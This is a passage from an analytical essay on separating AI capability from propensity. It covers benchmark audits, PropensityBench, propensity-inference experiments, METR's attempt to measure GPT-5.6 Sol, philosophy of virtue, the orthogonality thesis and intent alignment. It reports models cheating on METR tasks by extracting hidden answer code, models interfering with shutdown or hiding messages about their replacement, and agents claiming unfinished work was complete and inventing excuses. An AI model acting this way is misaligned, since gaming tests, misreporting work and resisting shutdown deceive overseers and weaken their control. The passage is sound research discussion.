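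*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited tests for agents, including R-Judge, in which a model judges whether a record of an agent's behaviour is safe. Scores that reward catching unsafe records, or that combine both kinds of mistake, had correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly passes, had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.32. F1, a common summary score, gives no credit for passing safe records, so a program that calls every record unsafe gets 0.69. Five real models scored lower, although they could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

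Across eighteen models, the same audit found almost no correlation (0.02) between specificity on R-Judge and performance on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. Among the first seven models, the correlation was −0.64, so the smaller sample misleadingly suggested that models with better specificity did worse on AgentHarm.

### Testing the choice directly

Testers can also supply the ability themselves and measure only whether the model chooses to use it. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) does this with 5,874 simulated scenarios involving cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that spread copies of themselves. The model has tools that appear to do the dangerous work, so it can choose to make a pathogen without knowing how. Models with safety training rarely choose the harmful tool in neutral conditions, so the scenarios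 add pressure, such as scarce resources or the prospect of more autonomy. Sehwag and colleagues report that models under pressure frequently chose high-risk tools for actions they couldn't have carried out unaided.

The design removes the most obvious demand on ability, but a model still has to understand what a tool does and recognise that it is dangerous. A weak model might choose a dangerous tool because it is confused. The pressure in the scenarios also makes the results hard to read as a rate. A model that chooses a dangerous tool in 30% of them may almost never do so in ordinary use, and the figure would change with the strength of the pressure.

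Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Propensity Inference* for measuring how a model's behaviour changes with its situation, instead of how often the behaviour occurs overall. In their example, one model interferes with attempts to shut it down less often than another. It may care less about its own survival, or it may be less inclined to meddle with any process that people have set up. These explanations predict different behaviour elsewhere, but the two rates can't show which is right. Testing whether the model interferes less when interfering wouldn't prevent the shutdown would give better evidence.

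They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something that people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends replacing it. Then they varied 12 factors independently. Six were "strategic", meaning that they would matter to a system pursuing its own goals, such as a conflict between its goals and those of the people it works for, a threat to replace it, or human review of its actions. The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, the date and the amount of irrelevant text. Across 23 models they collected 628,653 samples, and fitted the same S-shaped function that item response theory uses:

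P(unsanctioned action) = σ(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b is a baseline for each model and workplace, and each c is the effect of one factor on the odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A change from 1% to 2% and one from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds, so they count as about equally large.

Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal shares of the behaviour, and the strategic share didn't clearly grow or shrink in more capable models. Telling a model to pursue a goal, or putting its goals in conflict with people's, usually increased unsanctioned behaviour. When either factor had a sizeable effect, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. More capable models tended to react more strongly to a conflict of goals, though this varied a lot between models.

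This design controls for ability better than a comparison between models, because it compares the same model, with the same weights, across conditions, but ability can still affect the results. Whether an action would work had little effect on what models did, which is some evidence that they weren't pursuing consequences. But this factor was less obvious in the text than the conflicts and threats, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't know whether the models noticed it. Irrelevant text may also make the important message harder to find, so it may add a task demand, in the sense used earlier, as well as influence what the model prefers to do.

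Tests also need to define unsanctioned behaviour carefully. In one scenario, a user asks for a time-sensitive email opposing a purchase, and a model is marked down if it doesn't send it. Recent Claude models almost always sent the email unless there was a conflict of goals, in which case they often asked the user for clarification first. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may have a harmless explanation, since a tense situation is a good reason to check.

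The behaviour was also rare. Early versions of the scenarios typically produced no cases, so the researchers had to adjust them until some appeared. Such tuning can make a factor appear to have an effect when it has none. If someone rewords a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat did nothing, because the wording was tuned to the original version. To reduce this problem, the researchers tested each adjustment on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models. They still warn that the results may not carry over to ordinary use, partly because some models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested.

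### When cheating changes a capability score

Tendencies can also distort tests meant to measure only ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the programming tasks a model can complete. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model over 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This "50% time horizon" is like the point on an ability curve where ability (θ) equals difficulty (b), with difficulty measured in human working time.

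In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol this way. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

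- Counting cheating as failure, its usual rule, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

Each figure rests on a different assumption about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. The first figure is too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. The last figure measures the ability to pass the tests by any means, including finding bugs. Leaving out the cheating attempts resembles Harding and Sharadin's proposal to discard outputs that aren't aimed at the task. Doing so left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. It could also overstate the model's ability, because a model may cheat mostly on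 tasks it can't otherwise do.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also believes that prompts and the exact wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If so, rewording the instructions could change the estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability by many hours without any change to the model.

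## Are good values a kind of skill, or can any ability go with any goal?

When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's programming tasks, METR could no longer tell how well it could program. Similarly, when a student copies an answer in a chemistry exam, the copying doesn't show how much chemistry she knows, because she may have known the answer anyway, but it does count against her honesty. Philosophers have discussed this difference between skill and virtue since ancient Greece, mostly while asking whether virtue is a skill. A virtue is a good and lasting trait of character, such as honesty or courage. It is close to a value in the sense used here, but what a virtue favours must also be worth favouring.

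If good values are a kind of skill, a model could learn them the way it learns to program, and models that learn better should end up with better values. If not, a very capable model might have almost any goal.

### Learning virtue by practice

The philosopher Julia Annas compares virtue with skill in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011). Beginners start by copying a teacher, whether they are learning tennis or generosity. To get further, they need what Annas calls "the drive to aspire", and they have to understand the teacher's reasons so that they can handle cases the teacher never showed them. Suppose a child has learned generosity by watching her father give money to beggars. She will go wrong when a friend needs an afternoon of her time, or when a gift would embarrass him, unless she has understood what the money was for.

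Annas also expects the learner to be able to state those reasons. In a passage that MacIver (2021) quotes in a blog post on the book, she connects the drive to aspire with the need to "give an account" of what one does. But she doesn't think a virtuous person has to stop and reason every time. Adams (2015), in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, credits her with explaining how practice can produce something better than a routine. For example, an experienced driver doesn't think through each gear change, but she is paying attention and would act differently if a child ran into the road.

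According to Emory Law's *New book explores practical side of virtue* (2016), Annas holds that virtue has the structure of a skill but, unlike skills, is related to the good and so to happiness. Stichter (2018), in *The Skillfulness of Virtue*, goes further and treats virtues as skills. He draws on psychological research into expertise and self-regulation, which means holding oneself to a standard and correcting one's behaviour when it falls short. On this view, a kind person is an expert at acting kindly, much as a builder is an expert at building.

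One critic objects in *How Did She Get So Good?* that this makes moral behaviour too intellectual. Someone who comforts a crying child is usually not checking her conduct against a moral standard. Many philosophers returned to the virtues because they thought rival theories made the same mistake.

Comparing good values to skills is attractive for language models because post-training looks a lot like practice with feedback. If Stichter is right, training a model to be honest is the same kind of task as training it to write good French.

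### Getting it wrong on purpose

The best-known objection to treating good values as a skill comes from Aristotle, in book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He compares the arts, or skills of making such as architecture, with practical wisdom, the capacity to deliberate well about how to live and to act on the result. In an art, he writes, "he who errs willingly is preferable" to someone who errs by accident, but in practical wisdom and the virtues, the person who errs willingly is worse. He explains that making has an end beyond itself, such as the finished house, whereas good action is its own end. A builder who puts up a crooked wall as a joke could have built a straight one, but someone who cheats a business partner on purpose has failed at justice itself.

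Philippa Foot, a British philosopher who helped revive the study of the virtues, took up the remark in her essay on virtues and vices. *Virtues and Vices* (2026), a summary with the same title as the essay, describes her example of someone who misspells a word on a blackboard to illustrate a point. If a pupil questions the spelling, "I did it deliberately" is a complete answer, but the same words make matters worse when the accusation is of acting unjustly or cruelly.

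This gives a test for whether a trait is a value or a capability. If doing it badly on purpose counts against having the trait, the trait is at least partly a value. Otherwise, it is a skill or some other capability.

A model that can add might deliberately give answers that are one too high. These errors don't reduce its ability to add, but they count against its honesty, because it is misleading the people who test it.

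Stichter replies in *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills* that motivation also matters to skill. Research on expertise suggests that people need strong motivation to become and remain experts, and we do judge performers by how committed they are to the ends of their skill, especially in the professions. For example, a surgeon who botches an operation on purpose is a terrible surgeon in the ordinary sense.

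But the reply doesn't remove the difference that Aristotle noticed. We would still say that the surgeon who failed on purpose knew how to operate. If she had failed through clumsiness, she would be less skilled and less guilty. An unjust person may likewise be very good at working out what a fair division would be. Justice thus seems to include a skill but not to be one, because it also requires a tendency to act on what one has worked out, and deliberate wrongdoing counts against that tendency.

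The test needs some care with language models. If a user asks for dialogue for a villain in a play and the model writes a string of lies, the falsehoods are deliberate, but nobody is deceived, so the model has not failed at honesty. "Badly" therefore has to mean badly by the standard of the trait itself. "On purpose" also needs a meaning that doesn't depend on what the model feels. Harding and Sharadin's notion of aim could supply one, since a deliberately wrong output is aimed at being wrong.

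### Cleverness and wisdom

Some traits seem to serve good and bad ends equally well. Foot discusses a murderer who needs courage to carry out his crime. In a passage that *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* (2009) quotes, she accepts that his deed took courage but finds it strange to call it a courageous act. She compares courage to a poison that doesn't act as a poison in some particular setting, so the murderer's courage is real but isn't operating as a virtue.

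Persistence in the Astra models looks like courage, in that whether it is good or bad depends on the goal it serves. Making a model more persistent therefore doesn't determine whether it will behave well.

Aristotle calls the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set oneself "cleverness". He thinks it deserves praise when the goal is noble but is "mere smartness" when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and the right goal, and Aristotle thinks that only a good person can see what the right goal is, because wickedness distorts our view of it. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

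Aristotle thinks virtue also depends on reason. Children and animals can be brave or gentle by nature, but without reason these qualities may do harm. He compares them with a strong body that stumbles because it can't see. So he agrees with Socrates that the virtues involve knowledge, but rejects his view that they are forms of knowledge.

On this account, values and abilities are different things, and neither is complete without the other. A model that wants to protect a user's privacy but can't recognise private information will leak it. It is less obvious that abilities are incomplete without good values. A thoroughly selfish person may understand other people's interests very well, since he needs to in order to exploit them. On Aristotle's account, he lacks a correct view of what is worth pursuing. Philosophers disagree about whether that counts as ignorance or as a bad preference.

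### Forgetting right from wrong

In *On forgetting the difference between right and wrong* (1958), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle approached that disagreement by imagining someone who is asked whether he knows right from wrong and replies that he learned it once but has forgotten. Ryle wanted to know why this answer is ridiculous, given that we forget all sorts of important things.

The blog post *Understanding Understanding* sets out the kinds of knowledge Ryle considers. If knowing right from wrong were a matter of knowing facts, forgetting it would be rare but not absurd. If it were a skill, it could get rusty, like a golfer's swing, and people could take a refresher course. Ryle thinks an educated taste comes closer, because someone who can tell good wine or poetry from bad normally prefers the good. But few people become connoisseurs of wine, whereas we expect almost everyone to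 know right from wrong.

Ryle's own answer is that learning the difference between right and wrong includes learning to care about it. He calls this "an inculcated caring, a habit of taking certain sorts of things seriously", in a passage quoted in *‘An Inculcated Caring’* (2022). On his account, "forgetting" is the wrong word for becoming less conscientious, because that is a change in the person and not the loss of a skill like Latin.

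Ryle's distinction between losing an ability and changing in character applies surprisingly well to fine-tuning. Suppose a fine-tuned model helps with requests it used to refuse. If it can no longer recognise which requests are dangerous, it has lost an ability. If it still labels them correctly when asked but helps anyway, the change is closer to one of character.

*Forgetting the difference between right and wrong* (McGrath, 2015) criticises Ryle's explanation and offers another. Doyle (2020), in *Remembering what is right*, thinks Ryle is broadly right but claims too much. In one of Doyle's examples, you reach for a steak in a supermarket and it occurs to you that eating meat is wrong. You can't remember why you came to think so, and you have no feelings about it. Ryle's argument implies that you don't know it is wrong. Doyle thinks you may well know it, but that your knowledge is defective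 because something that normally comes with moral belief is missing.

Doyle explains this by separating two readings of motivational internalism, the view that moral belief always comes with motivation. On the strong reading, the belief is itself a kind of motive, so nobody could hold it and be unmoved. On the weaker reading, "moral belief" is just our name for a belief that has motivation attached. He compares such beliefs to planets. Nothing counts as a planet unless it orbits a star, but the Earth could exist as the same lump of rock in a universe without stars. In the same way, someone could believe that an act is wrong and not care, though we would hesitate to call this a genuine moral belief.

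Doyle prefers the weaker reading, partly because depressed people seem to keep their moral beliefs while losing the motivation to act on them. If he is right, Ryle has shown something about how we use the word "know", but a person could still have the information without caring.

### Words like "honest" and "cruel"

The test of willing error works best when we can describe what somebody did before we decide whether it was good. This is difficult with some words, such as "cruel". A parent who hears that a teacher is very cruel learns something about his behaviour and also hears a criticism of him.

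Hilary Putnam uses this example in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). Bernard Williams had earlier called such concepts "thick" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), with examples such as cowardice, brutality and gratitude. He described them as world-guided, because the facts determine whether they apply, and action-guiding, because applying them usually gives someone a reason to act. "Honest" works the same way. "Good" and "right" are thin by comparison, because they evaluate an act without describing it in much detail.

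One response is to split a thick word into a plain description and an attitude. "Cruel" might mean "causes great suffering", with disapproval added. The philosopher R. M. Hare defended a view of this kind. Putnam replies that the description by itself picks out the wrong cases. Before surgeons had anaesthetics, they caused terrible pain without being cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop him from developing his talent may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain. To know which acts count as cruel, you need to understand what the people who use the word are objecting to.

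Graders who test a model's conduct have to understand the point of a word like "cruel" to apply it well. If their instructions define a cruel reply as one that upsets the user, a gentle explanation of a bad medical result will count as cruel and a flattering lie won't. A model also has to understand the point of the word to predict how people will use it in new cases, so learning ordinary vocabulary involves learning a good deal about what people value.

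But even if a capability requires a grasp of certain values, it does not follow that a model with that capability shares them. Williams himself thought that an outsider, such as an anthropologist, could learn to apply a community's thick concepts correctly without adopting its values, as long as he could imagine seeing things from its point of view.

Putnam accepted a distinction between facts and values but rejected the belief that every meaningful statement must fall on one side or the other. A distinction can be useful in some contexts, as the one between chemical and non-chemical judgements is, without dividing everything into two classes. Similarly, long division can be a clear case of a capability and a taste for risk a clear case of a tendency, even if honesty turns out to be some of each. The existence of clear cases therefore doesn't prove that honesty must be one or the other.

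### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known modern claim that abilities and goals are independent comes from Nick Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He calls it the orthogonality thesis, picturing intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, along which possible agents can vary freely. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom sees nothing paradoxical about a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to count grains of sand or to make as many paperclips as possible.

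Bostrom claims only that "more or less" any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with "more or less" any final goal. "More or less" allows for exceptions. For example, a very simple system may be unable to represent a goal that involves elaborate concepts, and a highly intelligent agent that wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, would soon make itself less intelligent. "In principle" restricts the claim to what is possible, whether or not anyone knows how to build it.

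Bostrom also uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end, which is very close to Aristotle's cleverness. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers think that certain goals are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit's example is a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at arranging for all his pain to happen on Tuesdays, and the thesis concerns only that kind of skill.

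Stated this way, the thesis is compatible with most of what Aristotle says. He agrees that a clever person can pursue a bad end efficiently, but he denies that such a person is wise.

### Could a superintelligence think its way to better goals?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to the use that people make of the thesis. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), they examine a standard argument that AI threatens human survival:

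1. AI may become superintelligent, and humans would then lose control of it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So a superintelligent AI might pursue a goal that is disastrous for humanity, and nobody could stop it.

Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" changes its meaning between the first two steps. The first step is plausible only if it is about AI surpassing humans in general intelligence, the broad range of abilities that lets people cope with almost anything, including the ability to ask whether their goals are worth having. The second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to goals without evaluating the goals themselves. The conclusion doesn't follow if the meaning changes, and they think at least one of the steps is false if it stays the same.

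Defenders of the argument can reply that an agent may think about its goal without changing it. A paperclip maximiser could consider whether paperclips are worth making, but it would need a standard to judge by, and if its only standard is the number of paperclips, it will answer yes. People who revise their goals after reflection often do so because the goals conflict with something else they care about, as when somebody leaves a well-paid job to see more of her children. An agent with a single goal has nothing else it cares about that could conflict with that goal. Aristotle's account supports this reply, because he thinks that deliberation begins from an end and that a corrupted person starts from the wrong one.

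They can also rewrite the first step to say that an AI much better than people at prediction, planning and persuasion would be hard to control even if it never questioned its goals. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly, though they deny that this would be superintelligence. It is still disputed whether a system could surpass people at planning in every field without also coming to question its goals. The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle this, because it would be true even if only a few odd and unlikely minds combined great intelligence with trivial goals.

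Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, have a more direct objection. They may argue that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these truths as it discovers the truths of physics. If Ryle is right that knowing right from wrong includes caring, the agent would then care about doing right. High intelligence would push every agent towards the same good goals, so goals would not vary independently of intelligence.

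A moral realist can deny that moral facts move everyone who learns of them, and many do. Even those who accept that moral belief motivates usually say only that it brings some motivation, which other desires can outweigh. A smoker who believes that he ought to stop, and wants to a little, may smoke for the rest of his life. Leonard Dung makes a related reply in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), arguing that the objection misunderstands what internalism implies. Bostrom also notes that an agent could have other desires strong enough to override whatever motivation its beliefs supplied.

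On the weaker of Doyle's two readings, a superintelligence could believe every true moral proposition, be indifferent to all of them, and go on making paperclips, though we would refuse to call its state genuine moral knowledge. Only the strong reading, on which a moral belief is itself a motive, challenges the thesis. Even then, the realist must show that this motive would outweigh the agent's other motives and that an intelligent agent couldn't avoid forming the belief.

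These replies seem enough to defend the thesis as Bostrom words it, mainly because he claims so little.

### Possible minds and trained models

Bostrom warns that the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent any particular goal, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence. The thesis also doesn't show that any given training method is likely to produce an agent with terrible goals, only that such an agent is possible.

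Someone could in principle speak perfect Japanese and know nothing of Japanese manners, but people who learn the language by living in Japan usually learn both, because the conversations that teach them grammar also teach them when to apologise. Pretraining may similarly teach a model good values along with abilities, since the text it learns from is full of human opinions about how to behave. It may also teach a model to behave like a swindler just as thoroughly. The orthogonality thesis would be true in either case, because it claims only that any level of ability could in principle be combined with almost any goal.

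Anyone who uses the orthogonality thesis to argue that advanced AI will probably be dangerous needs a further premise about how developers actually produce AI, and so does anyone who expects capable models to be good. The training experiments discussed later give some evidence about which combinations of abilities and goals current methods produce.

### Which generalises further?

Much of the disagreement about that missing premise concerns generalisation, which means behaving as intended in situations unlike those in training. Annas describes the same problem in human learners. A child who only copies her father's generosity behaves well until she meets a case he never showed her.

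Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, expects models to be like that child. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) he predicts a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities begin to generalise far beyond its training, until it can master fields such as physics and bioengineering. He thinks its good conduct won't generalise with them and will turn out to have been shallow.

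His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire because these led them to leave more descendants. Once humans could reason about this, they invented contraception and kept the pleasures rather than starting to pursue descendants for their own sake. Human abilities kept working far from the conditions in which they evolved, even taking people to the Moon, but what people wanted no longer matched what evolution had selected for.

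In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, gives a reason to expect the difference. An agent with a false belief about the world will make wrong predictions, and these failures will tend to correct the belief. Nothing comparable corrects a goal that matched its makers' wishes during training but departs from them elsewhere, because an agent can pursue such a goal with complete success. Aristotle's clever bad man similarly deliberates correctly and gets what he was after.

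In *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that a model's alignment with human values probably extends to more new situations than its capabilities do. People write about their values constantly, so a model learns a great deal about them in pretraining, with almost no extra training. He also thinks that judging an outcome is usually simpler than bringing it about. For example, most people can tell whether a country is at war, but hardly anyone knows how to end a war. A model should therefore be able to recognize the outcomes people want even in situations where it doesn't know how to produce them.

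Both arguments have gaps. Unlike evolution, developers can watch how their products behave, retrain them, and describe to them what they are being selected for. The evolution analogy also depends on a rapid jump in ability that leaves no time for correction. Millidge's argument shows that a model is likely to understand what people value, but a model could understand those values without sharing them, as Williams's anthropologist does. Post-training has to turn the understanding into conduct, and the argument is much weaker on that step. Judging a plan is also harder than judging an outcome. A plan to cut a hospital's costs may look excellent to somebody who can't foresee which patients it will harm, so good judgement about plans may need a lot of ability.

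Millidge supported his view by noting that AI agents performed poorly on long tasks, which suggested that acting effectively was harder to learn than understanding what people want. Agents have improved a great deal since. GPT-5.6 Sol could complete long programming tasks but often cheated on them, which may look like the pattern Soares predicted, in which ability improves faster than conduct.

Another possible explanation is that training rewarded the model for cheating, and the model carried the habit over to METR's tasks. In that case its tendency would have generalised very well, but it would have been the wrong tendency. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know what the training rewarded, which OpenAI knows and METR mostly doesn't. The two also call for different precautions. A developer who had rewarded the wrong thing could change the rewards. But if Soares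 is right, even a model that had behaved perfectly under the right rewards could stop doing so once its abilities went far enough beyond what those rewards covered.

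## Is knowing when to help and when to refuse a skill or a preference?

Both explanations of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating depend on a difference between being good at a task and doing what people wanted. Helpfulness makes that difference hard to see, because an assistant is useless unless it tries to meet requests and sometimes succeeds.

### Trying to help and succeeding

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop training on human ratings, separated skill from preference in an influential definition. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he called an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He called this property "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research.

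His model is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what her boss wants. She may misread an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not know that her boss would mind it. None of this counts against her alignment, because the definition concerns her motives, not her knowledge or ability. If she buys her boss apples because she thinks he likes them, but he prefers oranges, she is still aligned because she is trying to get him what he wants, and learning his tastes would improve her work without making her more aligned.

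This distinction is close to the earlier one between how often a model aims at a task and how often it succeeds when it does, but the two treat misunderstanding differently. A model that misreads a request isn't aiming at the task the user had in mind, but it may still be trying to please the user, and so be aligned in Christiano's sense. One could test for this kind of alignment by changing what the model knows about the user while keeping the request the same. If a shopping agent buys oranges as soon as it learns that the user prefers them, its earlier purchases were probably also aimed at what the user wanted.

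Christiano admits that his definition is imprecise. He thinks it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" to an AI system, and even harder to pin down "what H wants", where H is the person. He also says that alignment becomes hard to talk about when a system is very weak. An assistant who can't recognise her boss or communicate with him is neither aligned nor misaligned in any useful sense, so even intent alignment requires some ability.

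### Does a better chess program do more of what its makers want?

A common objection is that alignment in this sense can't be told apart from ability. People who write chess programs want them to win, so a program that wins more seems more aligned as well as more capable. Similarly, larger language models tend to give answers closer to what users hoped for.

But the objection conflates trying with succeeding. A weak chess program and a strong one both pick the best move they can find, and they differ only in how good that move is. A difference in alignment would look more like a program that finds the winning move but plays a worse one to keep its opponent interested.

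The objection can also be made about research. Training on human ratings began as a way to make models behave as people intend, but it also made them better at carrying out tasks, so it is hard to say whether the people who developed it were working on alignment or on capabilities. The best reply is that alignment and capability are properties of AI systems, not of research. One discovery can affect both, just as early physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also govern objects on Earth. On this view, the two properties are distinct even though research projects can't be sorted into one or the other. This supports only the claim that they can be separated in concept.

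### InstructGPT

InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2022, is a well-known early case of a language model becoming more helpful without becoming larger. OpenAI took GPT-3, a pretrained model, and trained it further on examples of good replies and on people's ratings. Human raters preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

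The smaller model almost certainly knew less, but it probably won because it answered the question more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the large model responds to the actual request 40% of the time and gives a good answer in 90% of those cases, or 36% of the time overall. If the small model responds to the request 95% of the time and gives a good answer in half of those cases, it gives a good answer about 48% of the time overall.

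GPT-3 had no settled tendency to treat a question as a request. Calling it able but unwilling to help would be misleading, since a person who is unwilling usually has a reason. The ratings used in the extra training may also have taught the model some skill in telling what an instruction asks for and what form of answer the person would like, which takes practice in varied cases. A human preference for one reply over another can't show how much of the gain came from new skill and how much from a stronger tendency to treat questions as requests.

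### Is understanding people part of being capable?

Some people go further and argue that knowing what others want is a capability like any other. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes an early example of the problem, an old operating system's DWIM ("Do What I Mean") command. A user who got an error message could type it, and the computer would try to work out what they had meant, often successfully. According to the column, getting machines to understand the intent behind our instructions requires understanding intelligence itself.

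The argument has become more persuasive now that models do long, loosely described jobs. An agent that has to make a website load faster needs to realise that the owner doesn't want it to remove all the pictures. If it removes them, it has failed at the job and will score badly on any realistic test of its ability. Developers who make agents more capable will then have to teach them what people want, which will also make the agents more aligned. Some would say that every capability involves fitting something to a purpose. Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish, for example, and the hard part of developing a cancer drug is finding one that spares the patient.

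The premise is right, but the conclusion goes too far, because a model could understand what people want without sharing their aims, like Williams's anthropologist. A salesman who understands what a customer needs can provide it or use that knowledge to sell him something more expensive. Training for usefulness will reward a model for acting on its understanding only when the grader can tell that it has.

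If "alignment" means that any part of a system fits its purpose, as in the broader claim, then a program with a typing error is misaligned. A reader commenting on the blog post *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* makes this objection, asking why every deviation from ideal behaviour, including ordinary buggy code, wouldn't then count as an alignment problem. We would still need another word for the difference between an honest salesman and a dishonest one.

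### When agents fail at long tasks

Graders have the most trouble telling good work from bad on long, open-ended tasks. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that many of the failures of AI agents on such tasks are failures of alignment. It draws mostly on one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer models. On large jobs, the models often stopped early and reported that they had finished. When an AI reviewer pointed out the gaps, the models made up excuses, such as time limits that didn't exist.

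In one case, the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several operations at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code, and in its summary the model described keeping the old functions as a way to maintain compatibility. When the researcher asked whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't.

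This last answer is the best evidence for Redwood's view. If the model could say at once that the work was incomplete, ignorance doesn't explain why it had reported otherwise. Redwood suspects that training had rewarded the appearance of success on tasks that were hard to check. It doesn't think the models were pursuing any coherent hidden goal, and it concedes that in many of its examples it is unclear how much of the problem comes from alignment and how much from capability.

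*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* makes a similar argument about invented facts, flattery and coding blunders. In its example, a military drone shoots a child, either because it can't aim or because it learned to shoot people in hats from training data in which all the soldiers wore hats and the civilians didn't. The post counts the drone that learned to target hats as misaligned, and points out that better aim would only make it more dangerous.

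However, the drone may be aiming at people in hats, or it may be aiming at soldiers and using hats as poor evidence of who is a soldier. Christiano would call the second drone aligned but mistaken. A tester could tell the two apart by giving the drone better evidence, such as a clear view of the child's school uniform, and seeing whether it holds fire. The post has the same problem with coding agents. It says an agent may sincerely try to do what the user wants without understanding that the user wants to keep certain files, but on Christiano's definition this would be a failure of ability.

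The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who asked whether models fail in a consistent direction. They divided a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a bias of −3 and no variance, so its average squared error is 9. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9, so its average squared error is also 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. A model that steadily pursues the wrong goal should look more like the first.

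Researchers tested reasoning models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models were not reliably more coherent. These results suggest that agents fail on long tasks mostly by making inconsistent errors. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* gives two reasons why this might happen without any unwanted motive. Long tasks take models into situations unlike those in their training, and chance errors can accumulate because each step builds on earlier ones.

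But a model can make random errors in its work and still consistently oversell it. If the models were merely confused, they should undersell their work about as often as they oversell it, but according to the Redwood post, they virtually never expressed doubts about its quality. Hägele and colleagues' measure also requires tasks with a well-defined right answer, and Redwood's complaints are mostly about tasks without one. It therefore seems best to separate failures of ability, such as losing track of instructions, from failures of conduct, such as reporting that work is finished when the agent can tell it isn't. Failures of conduct persist in newer models, as the omissions in GPT-6.2 Astra's reports show.

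### Refusal as a detection problem

Trying to help is clearly the right response to most requests, but a model also has to detect the ones it should refuse. Engineers who worked on radar faced a similar problem. An operator who reports every flicker on the screen will catch every aircraft but raise many false alarms, while a more cautious operator will raise fewer but miss some aircraft. The engineers developed signal detection theory, which describes an operator with two numbers, one for how well he can tell aircraft from noise and one for how much evidence he needs before reporting an aircraft.

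To apply the theory to a language model, imagine that each request gives the model some impression of danger, which we can put on a scale. Harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, and each forms a bell curve of the same width. The model refuses every request that scores above a certain threshold. Testers can't see the scores, but they can work backwards from two rates. H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses:

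d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a rate into a distance along a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives 0, 70% gives 0.52 and 90% gives 1.28, while 30% and 10% give −0.52 and −1.28. The sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The threshold, c, is measured from the point halfway between them, so a negative c means the model tends to refuse and a positive c means it tends not to.

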